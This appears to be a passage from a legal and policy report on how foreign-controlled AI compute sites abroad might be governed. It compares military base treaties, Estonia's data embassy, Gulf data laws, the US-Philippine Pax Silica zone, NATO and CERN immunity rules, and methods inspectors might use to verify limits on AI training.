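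Britain also agreed in 1960 to give Cyprus financial aid that the two governments would review every five years. It paid the £12 million due before 1965 and has paid nothing under that arrangement since. In 1973, the Foreign Office described the aid as compensation for keeping the bases, but said "naturally we did not admit it to the Cypriots".

Cyprus also complained earlier than Britain implies. In 1964 its foreign minister told the UN Security Council that the 1960 treaties were incompatible with self-determination. British diplomats suggested leaving the question until violence on the island had ended. The island is still divided, so Britain would be relying partly on a delay it had encouraged.

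#### Is British sovereignty limited to military use?

In 1991 Cyprus's Supreme Court held that the sovereign base areas were neither a state nor a colony, and that Britain had kept sovereignty there "for military and defence purposes only". The court thus accepted British sovereignty but limited what Britain could do with it. Since 2007 the Cypriot parliament has called Britain's rights remnants of colonialism, which suggests that Britain should not have sovereignty there.

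The UK Supreme Court's ruling in the refugees' case supports the colonial argument. The judges held that Britain had kept part of its existing colony, and Cyprus used that finding against Britain in the Chagos hearings. But the older argument about military purposes would be more useful against a commercial compute site, because Cyprus could object to the site without first proving that the whole base area was unlawful.

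A more radical argument would avoid the dispute about consent by holding that a people cannot lawfully waive its right to self-determination. Politis' *Experts Weigh Cyprus's Options on British Bases* reports that former attorney general Costas Clerides has recalled this as Cyprus's position. Politis' *The Legal Status of the British “Sovereign” Base Areas (SBA’s) in Cyprus* adds that a treaty conflicting with such a fundamental rule is void.

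That argument could also void the clauses that benefit Cyprus, because under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that was void for this reason from the start would fail as a whole. The convention does not apply to earlier treaties, so Cyprus would have to show that the same rule already existed in 1960.

#### Who would have to agree?

Achilleas Emilianides, a law professor at the University of Nicosia, told the Bar Association that Cyprus and Britain could renegotiate without Turkey, as they had left it out of their agreements on EU membership, Brexit and development. Mehmet Ali Talat, a former Turkish Cypriot leader, disagrees. He told the Cyprus Mail that the bases should go, but only after the island's two communities reached a settlement, because Turkish Cypriots would not let the Greek Cypriot leadership decide alone.

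Cyprus would also have trouble getting a court to hear its case. Britain's general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction excludes disputes with other Commonwealth countries, and Cyprus is a member. Cyprus could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as the Assembly did for Chagos, but Hadjigeorgiou finds it hard to see how the court would rule on the question by either route.

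### Guantánamo Bay: a lease that the host cannot end

The United States holds about 117 square kilometres at Guantánamo Bay without claiming sovereignty. The US Congress made the right to naval stations a condition of withdrawing the American troops then occupying Cuba. Under the 1903 lease, Cuba kept "ultimate sovereignty" and the United States received "complete jurisdiction and control". A 1934 treaty continued the lease until both governments agree to change it or the United States abandons the base.

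Fidel Castro's government, which took power in 1959, holds that the United States imposed the lease by force. The rent is about $4,085 a year. Cuba cashed one cheque in 1959, which Castro later attributed to confusion, and has refused to cash the rest. Refusing the money has not ended the lease, because nothing in the agreements lets Cuba end it that way.

#### The water cut-off

In February 1964, the US Coast Guard seized four Cuban fishing boats off Florida, and Castro responded by cutting off the water supply to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The US Navy shipped water in by tanker and built a desalination plant that began working within months. Castro accused the Americans of still stealing Cuban water, so the base's commander had a section of the pipe cut out to prove him wrong. The base also dismissed many of the Cubans who commuted to work there.

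When Cuba cut off water to the US base at Guantánamo Bay, it gave the United States a reason to make the base self-sufficient, and Cuba lost its most effective means of pressure. A compute site could also prepare for a loss of water, but replacing the host's electricity would be far harder.

#### The limits on use

The 1903 lease of Guantánamo Bay allows the United States to use the land for coaling or naval stations "and for no other purpose", and a second agreement that year bars commercial and industrial enterprises. A McDonald's has nevertheless operated on the base since 1986. Cuba has objected to American uses of the land, but the lease provides no court or arbitrator to enforce the limits.

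The lease would probably allow a naval computing centre and would clearly rule out a commercial cloud business, but the United States could run either. A host that wants to limit how a compute site is used should therefore insist on inspections and a tribunal as well as a list of permitted purposes.

#### The courts

From 2002 the United States held suspected terrorists at Guantánamo. The government argued that American courts could not hear cases from the foreign prisoners because Cuba was sovereign there. In *Rasul v. Bush* (2004), the Supreme Court held that federal law let the prisoners challenge their detention in American courts. Congress tried to remove that right, but in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the court held that the Constitution protected it. The majority reasoned that the United States had complete control of the base in practice, regardless of the lease's wording.

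The rulings concerned people in detention, so they would not automatically bring every dispute at a compute site into the controlling state's courts. But they suggest that a government would struggle to treat the site as beyond its own law. If guards at an American-run site locked up an engineer they suspected of stealing model weights, the engineer might be able to challenge the detention in Washington.

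### Which threats did sovereignty remove?

Because Britain has sovereignty over its base areas in Cyprus, Cyprus cannot evict it by giving notice. Britain kept the areas through a coup, an invasion and several changes of government in Cyprus without having to negotiate a new right to stay. It also does not have to ask Cyprus before each operation, whereas the United States must ask Spain.

Guantánamo shows that a state can get much of this protection from a lease. But the wording of the lease doesn't fully explain why the base is still there, since France also had mutual-consent agreements with the United States and ended them. The United States was willing to leave an ally rather than use force, while Cuba had little hope of removing American forces that intended to stay. If a controlling state would not send troops to hold a data centre against the host government, permanent rights to the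 land may protect it less than they appear to.

Sovereignty did little to secure supplies or prevent attacks. The base areas still rely on the Republic of Cyprus for electricity, and British control made Akrotiri a target. Iran also launched missiles towards Diego Garcia in March 2026. That island is too remote for a hostile neighbour to control its electricity grid, but few places are both that remote and suitable for a large compute site.

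In Cyprus and Mauritius, sovereignty also created a grievance that an ordinary base does not. The dispute is about decolonisation as well as military policy, so even a government that values British protection can call for the land back. A new SBA might avoid the legal problem of decolonisation if an independent state freely gave up uninhabited land, since international law generally allows states to cede territory. But the political problem could return with the next generation, which would have had no say.

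Finally, as the sovereign, Britain had no clear duty to keep its neighbours informed. A compute-site agreement could require the controlling state to warn the host immediately of an attack, a fire or a dangerous failure. This would place very little burden on the controlling state, and the lack of such a warning helped reopen the dispute over Akrotiri.

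## What have states already tried for data centres and AI zones?

Britain and the United States acquired their enclaves long before states needed to protect servers abroad. In 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first treaty for one country's data centre inside another, which lets Estonia keep copies of government data in Luxembourg. The treaty involves no troops or transfer of territory, but it protects machines and data more clearly than any of the military agreements.

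### How does Estonia's data embassy work?

Estonia keeps many of its public records digitally, so losing its servers to an invasion or a cyberattack could make it hard to prove who its citizens are or who owns a house. Euronews (2019) reported that Estonia was entrusting terabytes of information about its citizens to Luxembourg to make its crucial systems safer. Patrick Houtsch, the director of Luxembourg's government IT centre, said the innovation was to provide immunity along with the data-centre service.

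Estonia and Luxembourg signed the agreement on June 20, 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve the agreement in Luxembourg's parliament, includes its full text and an explanatory memorandum. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia pays rent for it and owns the equipment it installs there.

The treaty protects the space, the equipment and the data separately. No Luxembourg official may enter the space without approval from Estonia's authorised representative, and nobody may search it or seize it to enforce a judgment. The equipment and software licences have immunity "from every form of legal process". Everything Estonia stores there counts as Estonian archives, which are inviolable. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

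All these protections depend on location, since the treaty refers to equipment and data on the premises. If a technician took a faulty drive away for repair, Estonia might have to argue that the drive was still protected. By contrast, the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable wherever they are.

#### Emergencies

Luxembourg can presume that Estonia consents to entry in a fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The Vienna Convention has no such exception for embassies, and Germany's supplement to the NATO agreement could keep firefighters out of classified areas. The Estonian rule would suit a compute site better, since firefighters could respond to a battery fire without first finding the authorised representative.

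The emergency exception could also cause disputes at a foreign-controlled compute site, because the treaty does not define "other emergencies". Suppose a model running there began attacking a hospital's computers. The host could plausibly call that an emergency and send officials in to switch off the servers. To prevent this, the controlling state would have to limit the exception to physical dangers, and a careful host would probably refuse.

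#### Ending the agreement

The agreement has no end date, and either government can end it on 24 months' notice. That is plenty of time to move a backup, but it might be too short to replace a large compute site, which can take more than three years to build.

After termination, Luxembourg may hand the equipment and archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify that person, it must protect the equipment and archives as it protects its own archives and pass them on only to a legal representative of Estonia. The drafters may have been thinking of an occupied Estonia with two rival governments.

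If negotiation fails, a three-member tribunal settles the dispute. If either government fails to appoint its arbitrator within three months, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. Britain's treaty with Cyprus has no such remedy when a government refuses to nominate its member.

### Why did it need its own treaty?

The Vienna Convention protects buildings that a state uses for its diplomatic mission. An unstaffed server room has no diplomatic function, and a national land register is not obviously an embassy's archive. The preamble to the Estonian agreement therefore acknowledges that the convention is "not sufficient" for hosting data and information systems.

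According to Luxembourg's memorandum, the data centre is not legally an embassy, although its privileges are largely based on the convention. The agreement does not give anyone immunity. If an Estonian engineer stole a drive, Luxembourg could prosecute the engineer unless another rule, such as diplomatic status, prevented it. The agreement is almost the reverse of a SOFA, which has detailed rules for people and very little about data.

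Estonia's data embassy treaty with Luxembourg protects only equipment that Estonia owns and uses to store data and information systems. A controlling state would therefore have to adapt the text for a compute site. Under the current wording, chips rented from a cloud company would not be covered, and the host state could argue that training a new model goes beyond storage.

Article 7 forbids Estonia to use the premises in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law, but Luxembourg, the host, has no right to inspect them for compliance. This matters little for a backup of the land register, but it would concern a host far more if the same room could train a model capable of designing a cyberweapon.

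The treaty also gives electricity less protection than communications. If a disaster interrupts communications, the premises have the same priority as diplomatic missions, but the treaty gives them no such priority for power. Luxembourg must still provide the space "in full working condition", which Estonia could reasonably read as including a working power supply.

### What did Bahrain and Saudi Arabia do differently?

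Bahrain used a statute instead of a treaty. Under Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018, data that a foreign customer stores in a Bahraini data centre can remain subject to the law of the customer's country. That country's courts and authorities can order the cloud provider to disclose or preserve the data. A foreign bank could therefore store its records in Bahrain and keep them under its home country's rules on who may see them.

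Bahrain's decree covers private customers, whom Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg leaves out. But the decree deals mainly with authority over data, so it offers much less to a government that wants to keep police out of a building. It is also easier to undo, because Bahrain can amend it unilaterally, while Luxembourg must give Estonia two years' notice and accept arbitration.

Saudi Arabia tried to combine the two approaches. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment, with three kinds of hub:

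| Hub | Who would run it | Basis for applying foreign law |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | An agreement between the two governments |
| Extended | An operator working under an agreement with a foreign government | An agreement between the two governments |
| Virtual | A service provider in Saudi Arabia, for customers abroad | Saudi Arabia's designation of the foreign state whose law applies to the customers' content |

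A defence ministry's own compute site would resemble a private hub. The extended hub may be more useful, because companies run most large data centres and SOFAs usually don't cover their employees. In their agreement, the governments would still have to settle matters such as who could try those employees and when Saudi officials could enter the site.

The draft allows 120 days for retrieving data when an arrangement ends, which is generous for model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and could be copied in about 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second. A dataset of 100 petabytes would take roughly 93 days even at 100 gigabits per second, leaving little time to resolve a dispute or repair a broken cable.

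A controlling state could use the 120 days to remove everything it had stored, but it would still lose the computing capacity and might have nowhere else to run what it removed.

Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted the law as of December 2026. Its cabinet named 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence" (Argaam, *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 'Year of AI'*, 2026), but the designation gives a foreign government no legal protection.

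### Can a data embassy become a compute embassy?

Under the World Economic Forum's "digital embassy" framework, written with the consultancy Bain & Company, a country short of electricity or land could run its AI systems abroad under legal protections agreed with the host.

The Tony Blair Institute acknowledged uncertainty about political pressure. Such sites could also deepen the dependence they are meant to reduce. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg is a backup, so the systems in Estonia would keep working if Luxembourg closed it. A government that ran its tax office's AI system only in the Gulf would have no backup, and the longer it used the site, the less reason it would have to build capacity at home.

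The guest state may depend on the US government as well as the host, since American companies run many of the most expensive data centres abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American providers may have to hand over data they control even when it is stored abroad. A treaty between the host and the guest would not bind the United States. Estonia reduced this risk by owning its equipment, but few countries could afford to buy 100,000 AI chips.

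Host countries have a similar worry, that they might supply land, power and minerals while foreign companies keep the chips, the models and most of the profit. This concern has been prominent in the Philippines, where the United States sought the most ambitious legal protection so far for an AI site abroad.

### What did the United States ask for in the Philippines?

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to organise AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and models, among friendly countries. The Philippines joined in April 2026. Members sign a two-page declaration that has no binding force or enforcement mechanism, according to the Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right*.

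On April 9 the Philippines' Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), the state agency that redevelops former military camps, proposed a 4,000-acre "Pax Silica Coordination Office" to Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. This proposal was the more important document for the land. The office's functions would include coordinating mineral supplies, industrial planning and private investment (Daily Tribune, 2026).

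A week later the US State Department announced an "Economic Security Zone" of the same size, about 16 square kilometres. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026) reports that the two governments were looking to set up "joint governance frameworks" and that the United States would contribute expertise in enforceable contracts and dispute resolution. The BCDA chose a site in New Clark City, north of Manila.

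Most of the zone would be for manufacturing, logistics and mineral processing. The Next Web also lists AI computing infrastructure among the plans, and the BCDA has discussed data centres with American companies.

#### Two requests in one

The Wall Street Journal reported in April that the hub would operate under American law and have diplomatic protections. Helberg partly supported that account when he visited the site on May 18. He indicated that the two sides could negotiate over treating the hub as diplomatic property under US common law, according to Manila Bulletin's *US wants American law to govern new Philippine AI hub* (2026). He argued that investors needed protection that would outlast a change of government in either country.

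Diplomatic status would restrict what Philippine officials could do inside the zone but leave Philippine law in force there. Applying American law would go much further. The agreement would probably also have to name the state whose law applies, such as New York, because each state has its own rules on contracts and accidents, and the US Supreme Court held in 1938 that there is no general federal common law.

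Manila refused both. Joshua Bingcang, the head of the BCDA, said, "That's their request, but we did not agree to that" (The Star, *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub*, 2026). He promised "no special arrangement" for the United States and warned that going beyond Philippine law could stop the project before construction began. Helberg later said that reports about immunity had taken his remarks out of context, according to *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance* (Munoz, 2026).

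### What have the two governments agreed since?

The governments had signed no final agreement on jurisdiction or the lease by late November 2026. Munoz, a Philippine Army officer writing for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, reported in August that the zone would operate without extraterritoriality or diplomatic immunity and that Philippine courts would have jurisdiction. Philippine officials have said much the same. Until the governments sign and publish a text, nobody outside the talks can check what exceptions it contains.

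The clearest terms come from a preliminary term sheet that the Philippine government released in April. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine-US 'economic security zone' eyes groundbreaking before Marcos steps down in 2028* (2026) describes them:

- The BCDA keeps ownership of the land, and the United States becomes the "master lessee", responsible for developing infrastructure and utilities.
- The United States pays no rent for the first two years. A separate agreement will set the rent from the third year.
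- Renewal requires the written consent of both sides.
- The BCDA approves the development plan and the companies that locate there, and it can impose penalties or end the arrangement for a breach.

The length of the lease is still uncertain. Bingcang said in June that Manila was considering up to 99 years (Constantin, 2026, *US-Philippines AI hub could draw $10bn, with a 99-year lease*). Philippine law has allowed foreign investors leases of that length since a 2025 amendment to the Investors' Lease Act. It is less clear that a foreign government counts as an investor under that act, particularly if it passes the land on to private companies.

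The signing has been delayed repeatedly. In April the BCDA expected a formal lease within six months. By July the two sides were exchanging drafts and aiming to sign in November, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL, US finalize draft for Pax Silica AI hub framework* (2026). President Trump visited Manila that month, but the American ambassador told reporters there would be no signing, according to Docot's *Marcos* (2026). Philippine trade officials then aimed to sign a framework by the end of the year, according to Smith's *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (2026).

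At a Senate hearing in August, officials said that foreign investors had not submitted a development plan and that consultations with local communities were incomplete, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026).

#### Immunity by another route

Even without diplomatic immunity, the United States still has state immunity, which a host country's courts generally apply to a foreign government's governmental acts but not its commercial ones. If the State Department stopped paying rent, the BCDA might first have to persuade a judge that the lease was commercial.

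Philippine case law suggests this could be difficult. In *United States v. Ruiz* (1985), a Philippine contractor sued the United States over contracts to repair wharves at the Subic Bay naval base. The Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the United States was immune because the projects served the defence of both countries and were therefore governmental.

Washington describes the zone as a matter of national security, which could help it claim immunity in a Philippine court, even though a factory or cloud data centre looks much more commercial than a naval wharf. The BCDA could avoid the problem by insisting on arbitration and an explicit waiver of immunity for lease disputes. The waiver should also cover enforcement, because winning a case does not automatically allow the winner to seize a foreign state's property.

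### How did the old bases shape the argument?

New Clark City is near the former American base at Clark, and Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) compares the hub's purpose with the base's role in containing communism during the Cold War. The BCDA was created in 1992, the year after the Philippine Senate voted against keeping the American bases.

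The proposed 99-year lease to Washington has an awkward precedent in the Philippines. The 1947 agreement on American bases was also meant to last 99 years, until the two governments agreed in 1966 to shorten it. To Filipinos who remember that history, the new lease sounds less like an ordinary property deal than it might elsewhere.

Philippine officials have therefore stressed that the project is commercial. Bingcang compared it with earlier work at Clark involving Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo said the project was an industrial site that would not produce ammunition. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called his country's involvement purely practical.

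This description matters legally as well as politically, because a foreign military base or facility would need a treaty and the Senate's approval, while a commercial lease might not need a vote. Munoz suggests that Bingcang kept the project within existing law partly to avoid involving Congress. If an American company built a data centre in the zone and rented most of it to the Pentagon, opponents could argue that it had become a foreign military facility and that the commercial lease was no longer enough.

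#### The campaign to see the draft

The refusal of immunity did not reassure opponents. *'Make Pax Silica deal public'* (Rosete, 2026) reports that Bayan, a left-wing alliance, demanded that the government publish every provision on territorial control, jurisdiction, regulatory exemptions, taxes and security. Helberg had said on a podcast that the first phase of the plan included the State Department "taking into custody" the zone. Bingcang denied that the United States would do so.

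About 6,000 people joined protests in Manila around Trump's visit, and police detained at least 245, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Docot cites. Protesters feared that the zone would displace farmers and indigenous Aeta communities and use scarce water, concerns that had little to do with courts.

Some supporters of the project also want it to be under Philippine jurisdiction, so the disagreement is not only between friends of the United States and its critics. A business group backed the hub but asked that Philippine laws, taxes, labour standards and courts apply to everything in it, according to Interaksyon's *Business group backs Pax Silica, calls for sovereignty protections*.

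Smith points out that a chip plant is not an air base, and that Filipinos can question Washington's terms without dismissing the threat from China. He also argues that people cannot comment usefully on an agreement they have not seen. Keeping the draft secret seems especially unwise in the Philippines, where a single Senate vote ended the last arrangement. A controlling state that wants its lease to survive several presidents may protect it better by publishing the draft early than by adding another clause on immunity.

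#### Whose grid?

Legal control also wouldn't settle how the zone gets its electricity. Munoz reports that the zone may need 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, or about 35–40% of peak demand on the Luzon grid. The Philippine government has offered only the land and expects private investors to pay for power and water.

Unlike the military bases in Cyprus, the Philippine zone would rely on a transmission network run by a company that is 40% owned by China's State Grid Corporation, unless it generated its own power. That would work against the zone's aim of reducing dependence on China. A planned 500-megawatt solar and battery project in New Clark City would cover only a tenth of the expected capacity, and less when the sun was not shining.

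### Would legal status have stopped the drones?

Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, power disruption and water damage from firefighting.

On March 10 the Saudi cabinet approved the Year of AI at the same meeting at which it condemned Iran's attacks on civilian sites, airports and oil facilities. Bahrain's cloud decree had been law for more than seven years by then. It established whose courts had authority over a foreign customer's data, but that was little use if water had damaged the servers holding the data.

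The Amazon sites had no diplomatic status, so the strikes don't directly show whether such status would deter an attacker. Older evidence suggests it would offer only limited protection. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake and later paid China $28 million for the damage to the building. The embassy's status probably strengthened China's claim for compensation.

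Foreign state control might make a compute site a more likely target. Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may not target civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would give a definite military advantage. That rule should normally protect a commercial data centre. If the controlling state also used the site to select targets or analyse intelligence, an enemy would have a much stronger legal case for attacking it, and the commercial customers' servers would be in the same building.

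Backups help with data more than with computing. A government can copy its records and model weights to several countries at modest cost, so that no single strike destroys them all. Spare computing capacity requires buying more chips, finding another large supply of electricity, and negotiating with a second host country, preferably one far enough away that the same war would not reach both sites.

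## Could a coalition run a site, and could inspectors check it?

In both the SOFA and SBA models, one foreign state controls the site. If six governments ran a compute site together, the host would need to know which of them was the "sending State" and whose courts would try an engineer who worked for all six. NATO faced this problem in the early 1950s, when it set up headquarters with staff from many member countries.

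### How does an allied headquarters work?

NATO's solution was a supplement to its SOFA, the *Protocol on the Status of International Military Headquarters* (1952), or Paris Protocol. It transfers most of a sending state's rights and duties to the headquarters. A supreme headquarters such as SHAPE, which commands allied forces in Europe, also has legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and appear in court.

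A coalition could create a similar body to buy the chips and sign the electricity contract. The coalition of democracies that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose has no formal structure, so its members would have to do this individually.

Creditors cannot seize a headquarters' property, but the host can still collect evidence for criminal and customs investigations. The headquarters' archives are inviolable. If the host doubts that a document qualifies for this protection, the headquarters must check it in front of a host official. A compute site could handle a disputed disk the same way, with a technician confirming that it held the coalition's model weights while the official watched but did not take a copy.

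The protocol treats damage by the headquarters' own employees much like damage by soldiers. The neighbours in the battery-fire example could therefore still claim compensation from the host government, which would share the cost with the coalition's members.

When a headquarters no longer needs something it bought from common funds, the members divide the proceeds of its sale in proportion to what they paid. This would work well for chips. If a cluster sold for €400 million, a member that had paid 20% of its cost would receive €80 million. Model weights are harder to divide, because every member could leave with a complete copy, however little it had paid.

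Under NATO's status-of-forces agreement, disputes that negotiation fails to settle go to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, rather than an outside court. The council decides by consensus, and a host that belongs to NATO has a seat on it. A host outside the coalition should not accept the same clause, because the other side would decide the dispute.

A host could leave the protocol while remaining in the alliance. France gave notice on March 30, 1966, the protocol ceased to apply there a year later, and SHAPE moved to Belgium. France rejoined NATO's command structure in 2009 but had to rely on ad hoc arrangements for allied staff, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'accession de la France au protocole* (2016). Canada signed the protocol in 1952, but it took effect there only in September 2023, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Protocol on the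 Status of International Military Headquarters* (2023).

#### Who would try a jointly employed engineer?

Criminal jurisdiction stays with the military authorities of the state, "if any", whose military law covers the person, rather than passing to the headquarters. An American sergeant and a German officer at an allied headquarters, for example, each remain under their own country's law.

The words "if any" matter for civilians because a headquarters can hire its own civilian staff, who may not be subject to any country's military law. The North Atlantic Council decides which categories of these staff have SOFA status.

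Suppose the technician in the earlier example, who causes a death by switching off a fire alarm, is a Dutch engineer employed directly by a coalition headquarters in Italy. If she worked for the Dutch armed forces and Dutch military law covered her, the Netherlands could claim the primary right to prosecute because she was on official duty. Because she works for the headquarters instead, no military authority can make that claim, so Italy can try her. A Dutch civilian court might also have jurisdiction, but the protocol would give it no priority.

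Joint ownership causes a similar difficulty with theft. If the American sergeant stole weights that belonged to the whole coalition, the offence might not be "solely" against the United States, as the NATO SOFA requires for the United States to have the primary right to prosecute. That right could then belong to the host.

A coalition could choose one member whose courts would have criminal jurisdiction over all jointly employed staff. That would be simple, but a French engineer might object to American criminal law applying to her because of who employed her. Alternatively, each member could pass a law covering its own citizens, which would leave out staff from countries outside the coalition.

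### What does CERN do instead?

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, is a civilian international organisation with its own legal personality. Its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) sets out its status in Switzerland.

CERN's land, buildings and archives are inviolable, and Swiss officials may enter only with the express consent of its Director-General or a representative. CERN's property is immune from search and seizure wherever it is and whoever holds it. This immunity would protect a faulty drive that a technician had taken away for repair, but Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg might not.

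CERN staff are immune from Swiss courts for anything they do, say or write as part of their work. Switzerland could still try a staff member for stealing equipment, because theft is not part of anyone's work. Under the agreement, immunity exists to protect CERN's independence, not to benefit staff personally. The Director-General therefore has a duty to lift immunity when it obstructs justice, if doing so does not harm CERN's interests. CERN's council decides if the case concerns the Director-General.

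This creates the opposite gap to the one in the Paris Protocol. Italy could try the Dutch engineer who switched off the alarm at the headquarters, but the host of a site with CERN's rules could not try her unless the head of the organisation lifted her immunity. The head might have told her to keep the machines running no matter what, and would then have a reason to refuse. A compute-site agreement could give the decision to a panel that included a judge from the host country, or lift immunity automatically when someone died.

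| | Paris Protocol | CERN's agreement with Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Offence by a jointly employed civilian at work | Host may try it | Host may try it only if CERN lifts immunity |
| Entry by host officials | No general ban, but archives are inviolable | Needs CERN's consent |
| Seizure of property | Only for criminal or customs investigations | Not allowed unless CERN waives immunity |
| Unresolved disputes with the host | North Atlantic Council | Three-member tribunal |
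| Notice to end the agreement | One year | Two years, if talks on revising it fail |

Immunity also limits contractors' legal remedies. CERN must provide a way to settle private disputes, and Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) requires the government to secure similar arrangements when it signs new headquarters agreements. Five companies claimed 430 million Swiss francs from CERN for extra costs, and arbitrators awarded them 45 million. The companies asked the Swiss Federal Tribunal to annul the award, but it refused to hear the case because CERN was immune (*Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*).

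The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in 1999, after two contract workers tried to sue the European Space Agency in Germany. It allowed Germany to respect the agency's immunity, partly because the workers had other ways to pursue their claims. A coalition that wanted immunity in Europe would therefore be wise to set up its own tribunal.

CERN also has two host countries. Under the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), each country's law normally applies, and its officials normally act, only on its own side of the border. Police may cross it in an emergency, and labour inspectors from either country may visit the whole site. If a contractor works on both sides, the country where most of the work will take place sets the rules on matters such as minimum pay, working hours and safety. Similar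 rules could help a compute site that straddled the boundary between Dhekelia and the Republic of Cyprus.

### What would inspectors have to check?

An arms-control agreement would also bring in inspectors, who might work for an international body or a rival state. A declared facility is a compute site that a government reports under such an agreement and opens to agreed monitoring.

Inspectors would first need to know which chips were there. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a register and that inspectors look for a random sample of the listed chips. Security cameras could show whether anyone moved chips between visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites.

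Counting chips does not show what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². A large site could reach the higher limit very quickly. If 100,000 H100 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of their maximum, the time needed would be:

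10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

Inspections that required two weeks' notice, as official visits to American bases in Japan do, would be useless against a violation that took seven hours. The draft treaty would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also describes a system in which inspectors are always present.

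#### Checking without seeing the weights

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to prevent large training runs without looking at the model. The operator would arrange the chips in groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Running a finished language model would still be practical, because only short pieces of text have to go in and out of a group. Training one large model across many groups would be extremely slow, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to its weights.

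For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes about three seconds at 400 gigabits per second but 13 days at one megabit per second. Inspectors could check bandwidth limits by examining the cables and switches, without reading any data. However, operators might find ways to compress the updates, so the limits would need regular revision. The limits could also make it impractical to generate images or video.

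Other checks would expose more information. The operator could log its work and let inspectors rerun parts of that work in a data centre that both sides trusted, possibly in a neutral country. Inspectors might also need temporary access to the code to learn how permitted work affects measurements such as power use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live at the site and accept limits on contact with their home country, because they could learn valuable secrets. In 2024 the two researchers judged that most of the methods they had studied needed years of development, so early inspections would probably depend heavily on people on site.

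### Could they do this on a military base?

Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspections could expose other secrets. They also see advantages in keeping AI chips away from other computers. If a building contains both, inspectors can learn much less from its total electricity use about what the AI chips are doing.

The need for inspection is a strong reason not to copy a military base. Base agreements usually restrict visitors to protect military secrets, as Germany's does for classified areas. A Chinese inspector who came to count chips at Akrotiri might pass military aircraft and, if Britain builds them, new listening antennae. Britain would have good reason to keep the inspector out, but China could then reasonably suspect that Britain was hiding an illegal training run, and the agreement might collapse even if both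 were acting honestly.

But rival states have inspected each other's bases before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors visited American missile bases in Western Europe. The five host countries consented to the visits in a separate agreement with the United States. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors under New START, a later American-Russian treaty, could count the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid their details.

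A compute site near a base could use similar precautions. It would need its own fence, gate and road so that inspectors never had to enter the military area. The two sides could agree in advance on a route through the building and on measuring equipment that both had examined. The operator could cover unrelated screens and machines.

Some existing precautions for protecting confidential information would go too far. During a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a site may log off its computers. Doing so at a compute site could hide the activity the inspectors came to check.

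#### Protecting the inspectors

Inspectors would need legal protection of their own. Without it, police could arrest an inspector or search her notes after she found something embarrassing. A SOFA would not normally cover her, since she would not work for the visiting force. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects inspectors from arrest and makes their papers and equipment inviolable. The head of the inspection organisation can waive inspectors' immunity from prosecution if the immunity would impede justice, much as CERN's Director-General can.

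For a site in an SBA, both Britain and Cyprus would have to grant these protections. An inspector without defence-related work there would normally have to arrive through the republic, so Cyprus could block an inspection by refusing her a visa.

#### What a fence cannot separate

A separate perimeter would not help if the same chips did both military and civilian work. If they trained a medical model in the morning and analysed military satellite images in the afternoon, military secrets would be inside the machines the inspectors had come to examine. The military work would need its own chips in another building. Inspectors would then want some assurance that nobody was using that building for a banned training run.

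Separating the site from military work may make it easier to inspect, but could also weaken the legal case for having it on a base. Britain's 1960 declaration apparently rules out a British government site for civilian research in the SBAs, and many base agreements limit the use of land to defence purposes.

### Who should be able to stop the machines?

If the host's courts have no jurisdiction over a site, other outside checks could also fail. The joint organisation might have legal immunity, and each member government could tell its own parliament that the coalition had made the decision. A few officials could then control a very capable model with little scrutiny.

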